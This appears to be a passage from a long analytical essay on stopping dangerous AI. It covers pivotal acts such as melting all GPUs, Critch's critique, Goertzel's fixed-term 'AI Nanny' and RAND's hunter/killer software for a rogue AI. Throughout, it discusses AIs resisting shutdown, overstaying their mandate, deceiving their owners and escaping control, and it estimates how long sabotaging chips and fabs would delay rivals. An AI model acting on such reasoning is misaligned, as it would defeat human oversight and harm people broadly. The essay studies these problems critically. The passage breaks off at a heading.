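Yudkowsky argues that no milder act would be within the reach of an AI too weak to be dangerous and still prevent everyone else from building a destructive AGI a year later. People who want to stop AGI can't do so now, because the people building it don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who want to stop them. They would need an AI that can work out what they can't, and such an AI is dangerous. As an example of an act that is too weak, he imagines GPT-4 improving public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be nice but wouldn't keep Facebook's AI laboratory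 from destroying the world six months later.

One possible way around this is to keep the AI locked up, ask it for a plan, and check the plan before anyone carries it out. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that if people can understand all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field. This seems too strong as a general claim, since people can check many answers they couldn't have found, such as the factors of a very large number. But nobody has a comparable check for a plan that affects the whole world, so he may still be right about pivotal acts.

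The AI couldn't practise burning all the world's GPUs. Developers can let a system fail at a game a million times, but people would notice repeated failed attempts to destroy GPUs. The AI would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well the first time it acted in dangerous ones.

The argument depends on the other developers refusing to stop. If their governments agreed to make them stop, people could shut down the GPUs without an AGI.

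Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* doesn't describe what the AI should do once the GPUs are gone. A wiki page called *Pivotal act* quotes a version of the plan that uses self-replicating nanosystems "(only) to melt all GPUs". "Only" rules out other uses of the nanosystems, but it doesn't require the AI to shut down.

### One task instead of all human values

The case for a halt depends on a distinction between two kinds of AI. One kind, which Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign, wants exactly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. People could leave it in charge forever and never need to correct it. He considers this far out of reach for a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to teach a machine without several tries.

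The other kind is a corrigible AI with a limited job. It doesn't share all human values, but it does what its operators ask and lets them correct it. An AI that melts GPUs has to recognise a GPU and avoid hurting people, but it doesn't need to know what makes a just society or what humanity should do with other galaxies, because people can decide those questions after it is gone. If it stayed in charge, as a guardian AI would, it would keep facing decisions that required the values its designers had left out (see "A guardian AI with a fixed term").

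For this job, "aligned well enough" can be a very low standard. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He sets the standard this low because he expects current methods to produce an AGI that kills everyone. An AI that met it could still fail the condition of restraint catastrophically.

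His strawberry task is a small version of the same problem. The AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, put them on a plate, and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI has to be very capable, probably enough to invent new technology. If it makes the strawberries, its developers have shown that they can get a powerful AI to pursue a goal they chose. If it then does nothing, they have shown that it is corrigible, or at least that it understands what people mean by doing nothing.

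Critics find the strawberry task odd because no one needs identical strawberries and it isn't clear what "nothing else" allows. The AI has to get the atoms from somewhere and may have to build laboratory equipment. A reasonable answer is to put everything the AI needs in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and require that it have no large effect on the world outside, whether directly or by steering events. That makes the strawberry task fairly clear, but it doesn't help with GPUs, which are all over the world. An AI that destroyed them would have an enormous effect by design, so its developers would have to distinguish the large effects they wanted from those they didn't.

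Yudkowsky thinks the limited approach is less hopeless than building a Sovereign but still likely to kill everyone. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, then trying to make it answer 555 for 222 + 222 while getting every other sum right. Training could perhaps produce that answer on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones the system's general understanding of addition would probably override the exception. He likewise expects an AI's general ability to pursue goals to override a trained exception for letting itself be switched off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded, looked for a consistent mathematical description of an AI that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to bring it about, and they didn't find one.

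### Why "and then stop" is hard to specify

Even if an AI wants to do one task and then stop, its designers have to define when the task is over. If the goal is a world without GPUs, the AI can't stop, because a factory could make another GPU tomorrow. If the goal is to destroy every GPU that exists on a certain date, the task has an end, but factories can make more the next day. The designers could add the factories to the task, then the machines that equip the factories, and then the engineers' knowledge. Each addition would make the effect last longer, but would also make the task more destructive and harder to finish.

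Even in the version with a date, the AI can't be certain that it has found every GPU, so it needs a rule for how confident it must be before it stops. Its designers could tell it to stop once it is 99 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the chips remain, but then 1 percent may remain. If they require near certainty instead, the AI has a reason to search every building on Earth.

Stopping also has to include any process the AI has started. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* proposes an abort button for an AI whose job is to paint cars pink. If someone presses the button while the AI is building nanomachines, the nanomachines have to switch off too. The entry suggests calling a plan "abortable" if the AI can quickly turn it into a low-impact plan at any time, which assumes that somebody finds a way to measure a plan's impact.

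A plan to burn all GPUs would be hard to abort safely. Suppose the operators press the stop button when the AI's nanomachines have destroyed half the chips, most of them in one country. The AI can stop the nanomachines, but it can't restore the chips, and a rival country now has a large advantage. Stopping at any point partway through could be worse than either finishing or never starting. An AI that understood this might conclude that the safest response to the stop button was to finish quickly.

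In Arbital's example, the car-painting AI should also avoid improving itself or gaining control of resources beyond what the painting requires, and it should ask its user before developing any new technology for the job. These limits would keep the AI's power in proportion to its task, which helps when the task is painting cars. But an AI that has to reach every GPU in the world needs so much power that limiting it to what the task requires would hardly restrict it. Asking the user about each new technology would help only if the user understood what the AI was proposing.

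### Critch on planning a pivotal act

Critch is concerned with how such a plan affects people long before any AI can carry it out. In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, he imagines an institution that intends to use AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. By "forcibly" he means any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The AGI might break into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots that find and destroy hardware without directly hurting anyone, or flood the media with campaigns to get competitors shut down legally. It might also just demonstrate what it could do and threaten competitors unless they shut down.

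In the first part of his post, he predicts how this intention would affect the institution. It would have to hire people who can tolerate opposing the rest of the world. They would distrust neighbouring organisations, which would then not want to work with them. As the institution grew, its members would know each other less well and people would move to and from other institutions, weakening the feeling of "us against the world". Members who voiced doubts might be suspected of betraying the plan. If the team did obtain a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves, and might do something rash that increased the danger.

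Critch offers no case studies to support these predictions. The internal breakdown isn't certain, since military projects have kept large staffs together under secrecy and hostility. But those projects had government backing and a declared enemy, while a private company would be planning an attack on its neighbours, and probably on its employees' former colleagues.

In the second part, Critch argues that even if other AGI projects are dangerous, it doesn't follow that the first group with AGI must destroy them. The usual premise is about what will happen if that group allows other projects to continue. Critch accepts the premise but would say "if the world allows" it, which doesn't assume that the first group must do the stopping. He reports that at least a dozen people have seriously argued to him that the first group should stop the others by force. Others joke that a laboratory should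 melt all the chip factories as soon as it has AGI, and he wants them to stop joking about it because listeners can't tell that they are exaggerating.

The third part explains why Critch accepts hardware-destroying tools for emergencies but doesn't want AGI developers to plan to use them. These emergencies include an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and a country that is developing one irresponsibly. For these he mentions non-nuclear devices that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, since they would do less harm than bombs. He argues that competitors would hear of developers' plans from departing employees, and that the plans would frighten them and lead them to race. He also warns that an AGI that told its owners to carry out such an attack might be deceiving them.

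Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch gave an example of what he would prefer. It is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it in their own territory. He concedes that coordinating them would be very difficult, but expects a gradual process to cause less alarm and involve less extreme risks. He also thinks the head of a company would be foolish to employ people willing to break into other companies for the greater good, because one of them might some day sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

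### The defenders' replies

Defenders of pivotal acts mostly accept that such plans have costs. One commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* objects that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone but never shows that they are worse than those of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Defenders point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. Governments haven't agreed on a worldwide ban on it, even after a pandemic, so defenders doubt they would agree about AI. Critch answered that his opponent was still ignoring the fear and panic that preparing for the act would cause.

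Another commenter under *Pivotal Act Intentions* denies that there is any fallacy. This commenter says that people who favour pivotal acts know governments could regulate AI but expect them not to, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if the person proposing it has no way to persuade humanity. A different commenter sees a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly safe superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while complete political power would make superintelligence unnecessary. Nobody is in either position, so any realistic plan needs some technical and some political ability.

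Yudkowsky objects to the immune system on other grounds. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asks who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure the authority in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He argues that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. I think this is partly right.

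Someone has to decide which computers to destroy, no matter who owns the pulse devices. But if many states own the devices, no single state or company can easily use the whole system against the others.

An engineer in the same discussion asked how the system would recognise a rogue AI. A device that sends an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion may in practice be a missile with a small warhead, so a false alarm could mean firing a missile into another country. Another participant said that imprecise detection would shut down harmless computers everywhere if it reacted quickly, and would let rogue AIs escape if it reacted slowly. Precise detection would have to work without further improvements or rely on constant software updates, which a rogue AI could try to corrupt. A distributed process therefore has as much trouble meeting the condition of identification as a single act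 does.

Other defenders want gentler pivotal acts. One suggests that an AGI could create software copies of the best human thinkers, who would watch the world's AGI projects and intervene in particular ones before they became dangerous. This defender objects that the stigma Critch attaches to pivotal acts would leave humanity unprepared if it needed one. The same person points out that harm can be likely to follow a policy even when the policy is unlikely to cause it. When American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, an AGI project that refuses to interfere with others might be unlikely to cause harm itself but fail to prevent harm from other projects.

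A sceptic in that exchange puts the chance that a planned pivotal act will be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suspects that the concept appeals to people because it replaces a confusing problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

The two sides disagree mainly about what governments will do. If governments won't act in time, the harms Critch warns about are just the drawbacks of the only option left. If governments might act in time, a company that plans to attack its competitors makes agreement less likely, and so helps create the situation that was supposed to justify the attack.

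### How long the removal would last

Removing rival AIs buys only as much time as their developers need to replace them. Suppose an AI deletes every copy of a leading model's weights but leaves the chips alone. Training the model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and its developers still have the training data, the software and 200,000 H100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that. Repeating the training takes

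5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds,

or about 72 days. An attack that deleted every rival model in the world would set this developer back by less than a season.

If the AI destroys the chips too, the developer has to wait for new ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first new chips take 14 to 24 weeks to make and that the factories then deliver 50,000 a week. Delivering 200,000 would take another four weeks.

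Destroying the factories adds a much longer delay. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that a new chip factory in the United States took an average of 918 days, or about 131 weeks, to build in the 2010s. The stages add up to the following delays.

| What the AI destroys | Time until the model exists again |
|---|---|
| Weights | about 10 weeks |
| Weights and chips | about 28 to 38 weeks |
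| Weights, chips and chip factories | a little over 3 years |

The last figure is probably too low. Every chip company would be trying to rebuild at once with equipment from the same few suppliers, who need chips for their own machines. In the forum discussion *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant assumes a delay of 10 years. Another doubts that the world would obviously be better off afterward. The first replies that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a 10-year delay would give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve the alignment problem, which would be pivotal.

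The calculation also shows how thorough the destruction of chips has to be. If 10 percent of the 200,000 survive, the training takes about two years. If 1 percent survive, it takes almost 20 years. But algorithms improve in the meantime. If the number of operations needed for an equally capable model halves every year, the owner of the last 2,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting about 3.8 years and then training for about 1.4, a total of just over five years. It may take longer, because researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. A state that had hidden 20,000 chips could have the model back in under two years, while everybody else was still rebuilding factories.

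Whether such a delay is pivotal depends on what people do with it. The fifty researchers in Arbital's example, who would run on powerful computers, could do three years' worth of thinking in less than three hours. But an AI that had burned the GPUs might have destroyed the computers they would need. Ordinary researchers would have three years to work at normal speed, in a world that had just lost much of its computing industry and was looking for someone to blame. Other states might also retaliate (see "States that sabotage each other's AI projects").

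### From a single act to an international halt

Yudkowsky and MIRI have since focused their public efforts on getting governments to stop AI development. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. The plan still involves disabling hardware by force, but states would do it under rules they had announced, and no AGI would be involved.

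Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international authority to monitor all computing power that could be used to build superintelligence, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. The halt would therefore cover both hardware and software, which addresses Yudkowsky's earlier doubt about delay.

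Later in 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, 1/500 the size of the run in the example, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the same 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations and about 2,500 years to complete the run in the example. A government could therefore miss a few small clusters without losing control. But if an AI melted the world's GPUs and then switched itself off, nobody would be watching for the next large cluster.

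The halt avoids the problem of making an AI stop, because people do the removing. They would have to maintain the halt for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous to build, and the plan depends almost entirely on acceptance by other states, which the pivotal act was meant to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect ordinary research to be a good use of the time. One use they suggest is making humans more intelligent, so that people who are better at the problem of making superintelligence safe can work on it.

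## A guardian AI with a fixed term

After removing its rivals, a guardian AI would stay on for a limited time to stop anyone from building new ones. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian that would watch the whole world and give up its power within 200 years.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

Goertzel wanted to delay the Singularity, a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, explains that this could happen if each generation of intelligent systems created a more intelligent one. Goertzel hoped for a good Singularity but thought nobody yet knew how to bring one about. His "AI Nanny" would protect people from dangerous technologies while they worked it out. It would have:

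- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world;
- control of a huge number of robots, and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings;
- an explicit set of goals, and a mechanism that chooses whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them.

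Its designers would program in the goals before launch. They include:

- a strong inhibition against changing these goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to cede control of the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water and housing;
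- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel says he picked the number 200 somewhat arbitrarily. He returned to the idea in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). Its abstract gives no number of years and allows for a nanny that holds back the Singularity either until people understand it better or forever.

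### What the term is for

Goertzel's case has five premises. The first is that halting technological progress is impractical. The second and third are that, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources, and people become less able to monitor what others are developing. The fourth is that an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. The first four alone would support a permanent guardian.

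Goertzel's answer to the central dilemma is to give the AI nanny a fixed term. The nanny stops anyone from rebuilding a dangerous AI while it is watching, and its power is meant to end once people have "grown up". Goertzel dislikes the idea and compares it to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary.

But none of the listed goals requires the nanny to delete itself after ceding control, and the AI that takes over from it would be more powerful and have no end date. People would therefore face the same dilemma after 200 years, with a stronger AI, unless they had learned by then how to build one they could trust. If they hadn't, Goertzel suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries. Each renewal might be reasonable, but enough of them would add up to the very long restriction that his last premise rejects.

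### Deciding when the time is up

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, the delay could last until a set time, until certain conditions are met, or forever.

A date is the easiest end point to check, but it still needs a careful definition. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a warning that if an AI sees nothing wrong with painlessly killing someone who will die in a microsecond anyway, its designers wouldn't want it to be able to redefine millennia as seconds. Similarly, a guardian that could redefine a year could stay forever without breaking its mandate. Designers could define the term as 200 orbits of the Earth around the Sun, which people can count without relying on the guardian. People would then know if it had overstayed, but they would still have no way to remove it.

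The other weakness of a fixed date is that it doesn't depend on whether people are ready. Read literally, "within 200 years" allows the nanny to leave early, but Goertzel says that if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, they would have to wait the other 180. This doesn't trouble him, because they would be safe and living well in the meantime.

A condition such as "when people know how to build a safe superintelligence" would avoid the wait, but somebody has to judge whether it holds. If the guardian judges, it decides when to dismiss itself. If people judge, they depend on information from systems that the guardian controls. The condition also can't require a guarantee of safety, or the guardian would probably never leave. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say it is unlikely that any method could guarantee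 that an advanced AGI will be friendly to humans.

### Reasons to stay on

Critics asked Goertzel why the nanny wouldn't make itself a dictator. He replied that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. This is a fair answer to the worry that power itself would make the AI selfish. AIs' general tendency to preserve their present goals would also help, since leaving on time is one of the nanny's goals.

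However, the nanny could overstay its term without changing any of its goals, because they conflict with one another. Handing over control could undo its work on disease and dangerous technology. After two centuries without poverty or involuntary death, a strong majority of people might also oppose the handover, and the nanny has a strong inhibition against doing what such a majority opposes. Goertzel's list of robots includes teachers, so the nanny might have educated most of the people it consulted. Designers could rank the end date above every other goal, but the nanny would then step down on that date even if it expected its successor to kill everyone.

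Goertzel also rejects the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that instrumental convergence would lead almost any AI to seek resources and power. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to the nanny because it is mainly evolutionary and requires competitors about as powerful as the AI itself, which the nanny wouldn't have. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead describe the argument as resting on standard microeconomic theory, and that reasoning doesn't require competitors. If they are right, the nanny would have to give its end date more weight than its reason to keep running.

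In *Introduction*, an editor's overview of the journal issue that included Goertzel's paper, Awret (2012) says that Goertzel wants AI designs to have both internal and external constraints. Internal constraints act on an AI's values, and external ones limit what it can reach. The nanny would be an external constraint on every other AI, but once it was running, its own constraints would all be internal. Engineers can build in a stop that doesn't depend on an AI's motives, such as an expiry date in a computer worm (see "Computer worms that deleted other worms and then themselves") or a licence that makes a chip stop working (see "Models, chips and services with a built-in stop"). But a guardian with its own robots and factories could presumably replace any chip that was about to expire.

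### The successor

The nanny's mandate to hand over to a more intelligent AI is hard to reconcile with its mandate to prevent threatening technologies. Somebody would have to develop and test the successor during the term, and a prototype more intelligent than the nanny is the kind of technology it is meant to prevent. The nanny would have to either forbid all such prototypes and hand the world to an untested system, or allow some and supervise an AI more intelligent than itself. Goertzel compares the nanny watching human inventors to an intelligent person watching a room full of chimpanzees, but a nanny supervising its successor would be closer to the chimpanzees' position.

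Designers could have the nanny return control to people instead. People would then have to prevent dangerous AI on their own. Goertzel's premises imply that they are increasingly unable to do this, and after 200 years nobody alive would have any experience of it. Goertzel says he has no idea what happens when the term ends, and that this is the whole point, because people will by then know much more about what is possible. Such progress seems plausible for theoretical work on AI safety, but less so for questions that researchers can only answer by building powerful systems.

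### Changing the goals but keeping the date

The designers will probably make mistakes, so the nanny has to accept corrections. Goertzel relies on it to stay open-minded about whether it has misread its goals. He concedes that it might also misread the goal of staying open-minded, and become closed-minded about its other goals. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

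Making the nanny open to correction also makes its end date less secure. Someone who wanted the nanny to stay could argue that it had misunderstood what "cede control" meant. If the designers ruled out any reinterpretation of the date, nobody could fix a mistake in it. They might do better to let people shorten the term but never lengthen it. This would stop anyone from talking the nanny into staying, but somebody with a hidden AI project would have a reason to talk it into leaving early.

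Sotala and Yampolskiy describe GOLEM, an earlier design by Goertzel that might keep a guardian AI's goals stable. An AGI with this structure would change itself only when it predicted that the change would serve its original goals better. Goertzel argues that it would either keep those goals or stop acting. Stopping is a fairly safe way to fail for an AI that is supposed to give up its power, but the people it protected would be left without protection, with no warning and perhaps a century before they were ready.

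### Whether a guardian is easier to make safe

The most important criticism is of Goertzel's premise that a nanny is easier to build than a fully friendly AI. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. If so, the nanny can't give people time to solve those problems, because they would need the solutions before launching it.

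Sotala and Yampolskiy are less certain, and conclude that the idea has promise but may not work. They point out that the nanny would need precisely specified goals, so that it stopped other AGIs from taking control without harming human interests, and that it isn't clear how much easier these would be to define than the goals of an AGI with more freedom.

Goertzel finds it wholly implausible that the nanny would be harder to build than an AI that rewrites itself until it is vastly more intelligent than its makers. The self-rewriting AI has to keep its goals through every change, which he thinks raises very difficult philosophical and technical problems. The nanny barely changes itself, so he regards it as "merely" a huge engineering project.

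He is probably right that limiting self-improvement removes one hard problem, but the others remain, and his list of goals makes them worse. The nanny has to predict the opinions of billions of people about events that haven't happened, so that it can avoid what a strong majority would oppose, and it has to run much of the economy to abolish scarcity. Yudkowsky has in mind a much more limited AI for a pivotal act, which could leave such questions to people. A guardian that only prevented dangerous AI would need much less information about human values, although it would still have to decide how much harm was acceptable in the process.

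Goertzel thought that giving an AGI the nanny's goals would be fairly easy if its designers wrote its goals down explicitly, as in his own OpenCog project, and harder if they copied the human brain without really understanding the result. Developers can't read the goals of today's neural networks in their weights, so these systems are closer to the case he considered harder.

Chalmers argues that even if people can build a safe nanny, it will be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody will probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI by the time the nanny exists. If ordinary AI gains one level of intelligence a year, and the nanny's goals, surveillance and robots take three extra years, a nanny whose builders have no lead will start three levels behind. They would need a lead of more than three years for it to start ahead. Chalmers wonders whether a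 worldwide project with far more resources than any other could manage this, but he doubts that such coordination is feasible. He adds that a single breakaway project before the nanny was finished could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried to build one.

### A singleton with an end date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be an AI or a world government. Goertzel's nanny would be a singleton with an end date. If it handed power to a stronger AI, that AI would be another singleton. Handing power to many governments or AIs would end the singleton but might restart the competition it was meant to stop.

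Goertzel thinks either one party acting alone or the most powerful governments, cooperating more closely than they do now, could install the nanny. He expects cooperation to become easier as the dangers become obvious. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a much more pessimistic view from the economist James Miller, who thinks a country losing a race to AGI might launch a nuclear attack to avoid defeat. A country that expected to live under someone else's nanny for 200 years would have a similar motive.

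The builders might also give themselves secret control. Goertzel replies that anyone who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password, so they would have a good reason not to do it. But that risk gives them a reason to avoid suspicion, which they could also do by hiding the password well. His other suggestion, an open and international development process, would be more reassuring.

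Some alternatives give less power to any one machine. The researcher Carl Shulman proposed AI inspectors that could see state secrets but report only treaty violations. Such inspectors might help establish a singleton in the form of an enforceable treaty. Goertzel and Pitt discuss a network of AGIs that would police one another and stop any of them from suddenly gaining too much power. In both arrangements, more than one party could object if the enforcement went wrong, but they would have to agree on a response.

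### A short stay or a long one

The right length depends mostly on how reliable the guardian is. Suppose that people have a 2 percent chance each year of learning how to build a safe superintelligence, and that the guardian has a 1 percent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong. The plan succeeds if, when the term ends, people have the answer and the guardian has not gone wrong. For a term of *T* years, the probability of success is

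0.99ᵀ × (1 − 0.98ᵀ).

The table compares this with a guardian whose yearly risk is only 0.1 percent.

| Term | Success at 1 percent yearly risk | Success at 0.1 percent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 27 percent | 33 percent |
| 55 years | 39 percent | 63 percent |
| 150 years | 21 percent | 82 percent |
| 200 years | 13 percent | 80 percent |

The rates are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. With these numbers, the best term is about 55 years for the riskier guardian and about 150 years for the safer one. A guardian that left as soon as people had the answer would do better than one with a fixed term, succeeding about 67 percent of the time at the higher risk and 95 percent at the lower. However, this would require somebody to recognise the answer reliably.

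The length of the stay also affects each of the seven conditions.

| Condition | A stay of 5 years | A stay of 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The guardian has to overpower the rivals of its own time | It has to stay ahead of 200 years of hidden research while hardly improving itself |
| Identification | It can look for familiar signs, such as large clusters of chips | It has to recognise kinds of AI that nobody has yet invented |
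| Restraint | It has less time to do harm, but may have to act more abruptly | It can act gently, but people live under surveillance for generations |
| Completeness | It has few copies and helper programs to account for | Its copies and robots may be part of every building and factory |
| Self-termination | People who remember life without it can take over again | Nobody alive has ever managed without it |
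| Lasting effect | Developers can hide their weights and wait | Nobody can wait that long, but the effect may still end with the term |
| Acceptance | Other states may tolerate a brief emergency | They have much more reason to resist from the start |

A long stay is clearly better than a short one only in making the guardian's effect last. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Goertzel and Pitt see no clear line between AGI and ordinary specialised AI, so the guardian would have difficulty identifying AGI even during a short stay. People could also weaken the guardian by sabotaging the sensors it needs to watch the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention an argument that people will widely sabotage a surveillance system that invades their privacy too much.

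People could combine the two ideas by giving the guardian a five-year term that ends unless they vote to renew it. Developers in hiding couldn't count on the guardian shutting down at the end of any particular term, and people would never be more than five years from a chance to end the arrangement. But the guardian would still have to accept a vote against it, and each renewal would leave people a little less able to manage on their own.

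## Software built to hunt a runaway AI

A guardian AI has to be in place before a dangerous AI gets loose. Without one, people might have to remove an AI already running on machines around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways the United States might try to do this. One is to release other programs against the runaway AI. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs. *Hunter/killer AI* would spread the same way, but would find the runaway AI and erase it.

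### The emergency Vermeer assumes

Vermeer calls an AI "rogue" if it operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. He considers only the most severe such incidents. In his scenario, the AI is connected to important systems and can act both online and in the physical world. It can keep itself running without human maintenance, and its goals lead it to threaten people on a large scale. It has spread around the world or soon will, and somebody has already established that it is an imminent, catastrophic danger to people in general and to the survival of the US government.

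He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out quickly and alone, because there might be no time for long negotiations with other countries. This rules out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI. He also leaves out missile strikes on power or computing infrastructure and high-powered microwave weapons, which he thinks would be hard to use on a global scale. He expects some of the excluded measures to be a critical part of any real response. He therefore compares hunting software with only two other extreme measures, and can't show that it is the best response to a runaway AI.

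### Digital vermin

Vermeer counts both programs as "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no freedom to act on their own. He credits the idea of digital vermin to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms that escaped from a simulation and spread wild on real computers. In Vermeer's version, people release the organisms deliberately. He treats the world's computers as an ecosystem that a new form of life, the runaway AI, is taking over, and the vermin as a pest that competes with it. They would fill each machine with useless calculations, leaving the AI less computing capacity.

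They would need:

1. enough hacking ability to get into new systems, stay there and run;
2. enough ability to modify themselves that they can settle in unfamiliar systems and compete with the runaway AI;
3. ideally, a built-in kill switch, so that people can stop or erase them after the crisis.

Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that the hunting software would have the necessary hacking ability, because the runaway AI would presumably have it already. That would show that software can have this ability, but the government would still need such software of its own. The quickest source might be a stored copy of the AI that escaped, in which case the government would be releasing a system very similar to the one that had just got out of control.

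He is less sure that the vermin could compete. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt faster than they do and wipe them out, or it might already have secured its machines well enough to keep them out.

He treats the kill switch as optional for two reasons. In an emergency this severe, slowing the AI down may matter more than repairing the world's computers afterwards. The AI might also discover the switch and use it against the vermin. A secret key could protect the switch, but in this scenario the AI may already be inside the computers that store the key. Commercial and legal kill switches could have the same weakness (see "Models, chips and services with a built-in stop").

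If the vermin take 90 percent of a machine's capacity, the runaway AI has to share the remaining 10 percent with whatever else runs there, which might be a hospital's patient records. Without the switch, the vermin would still take 90 percent after the AI is gone. They would fail the conditions of restraint and self-termination even if they worked exactly as intended.

The switch might not last, because the vermin have to modify themselves. If one copy in a million accidentally loses its switch, the stop command will remove all the others and leave that copy with free computing power all over the world. Each attempt to remove the vermin will leave behind the ones that are hardest to remove. The ability to evolve, which is supposed to let them keep up with the AI, therefore makes it harder to guarantee that they will ever stop. It also fits poorly with the description of them as tools with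 restricted freedom.

### Hunter/killer AI

Vermin could only hold a runaway AI back. A hunter/killer AI would have to eradicate it, and for this Vermeer lists three minimum requirements:

1. the same hacking ability as the vermin;
2. the ability to disrupt, contain or erase an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power;
3. lasting human control, or goals that effectively match those of humans.

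The list doesn't require the hunter to delete itself when it has finished, although programmers have built this into much simpler software (see "Computer worms that deleted other worms and then themselves"). If people really did keep control, they could order it to stop, so self-termination would depend entirely on the third requirement.

The list also leaves out how the hunter would identify the runaway AI. It could search for files identical to the AI's weights, but the AI could avoid detection by changing its weights slightly, and the search might also flag harmless copies held by the AI's developers. Searching for suspicious behaviour would be risky because the hunter also breaks into computers, copies itself and resists removal. If the United States and China each released a hunter, each might identify the other as the runaway AI.

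### Independence against human control

Vermeer's main doubt is whether a hunter could be strong enough to win and still be under human control. The runaway AI can act without anyone's permission, so a hunter that needs permission might be unable to compete.

If the two AIs are fighting over 10,000 machines and a person takes one minute to approve each erasure, one person would need almost seven days to approve them all. A hundred people working without pausing would still need 100 minutes, and the runaway AI could have moved to other machines by then.

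The operators could speed up the hunt by approving whole classes of action in advance. For example, they could let the hunter erase any copy it finds but forbid it to touch hospitals or power stations. The runaway AI would then have a reason to move there. Every rule that protects something valuable from the hunter also creates a safe place for the AI, so the condition of restraint conflicts with completeness.

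Vermeer also considers pairing the hunter with a "guardrail AI", which would supervise it at machine speed. He worries that the guardrails might restrict the hunter so much that it lost to the runaway AI. People would also have to trust the guardrail AI, which moves the problem of control to another system.

If the operators loosened their control over the hunter and it won, it would have defeated the most capable opponent in the world and would be running on the machines it had cleared. Vermeer warns that such a tool could become "a secondary problem".

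### The advantage of dedicated computing power

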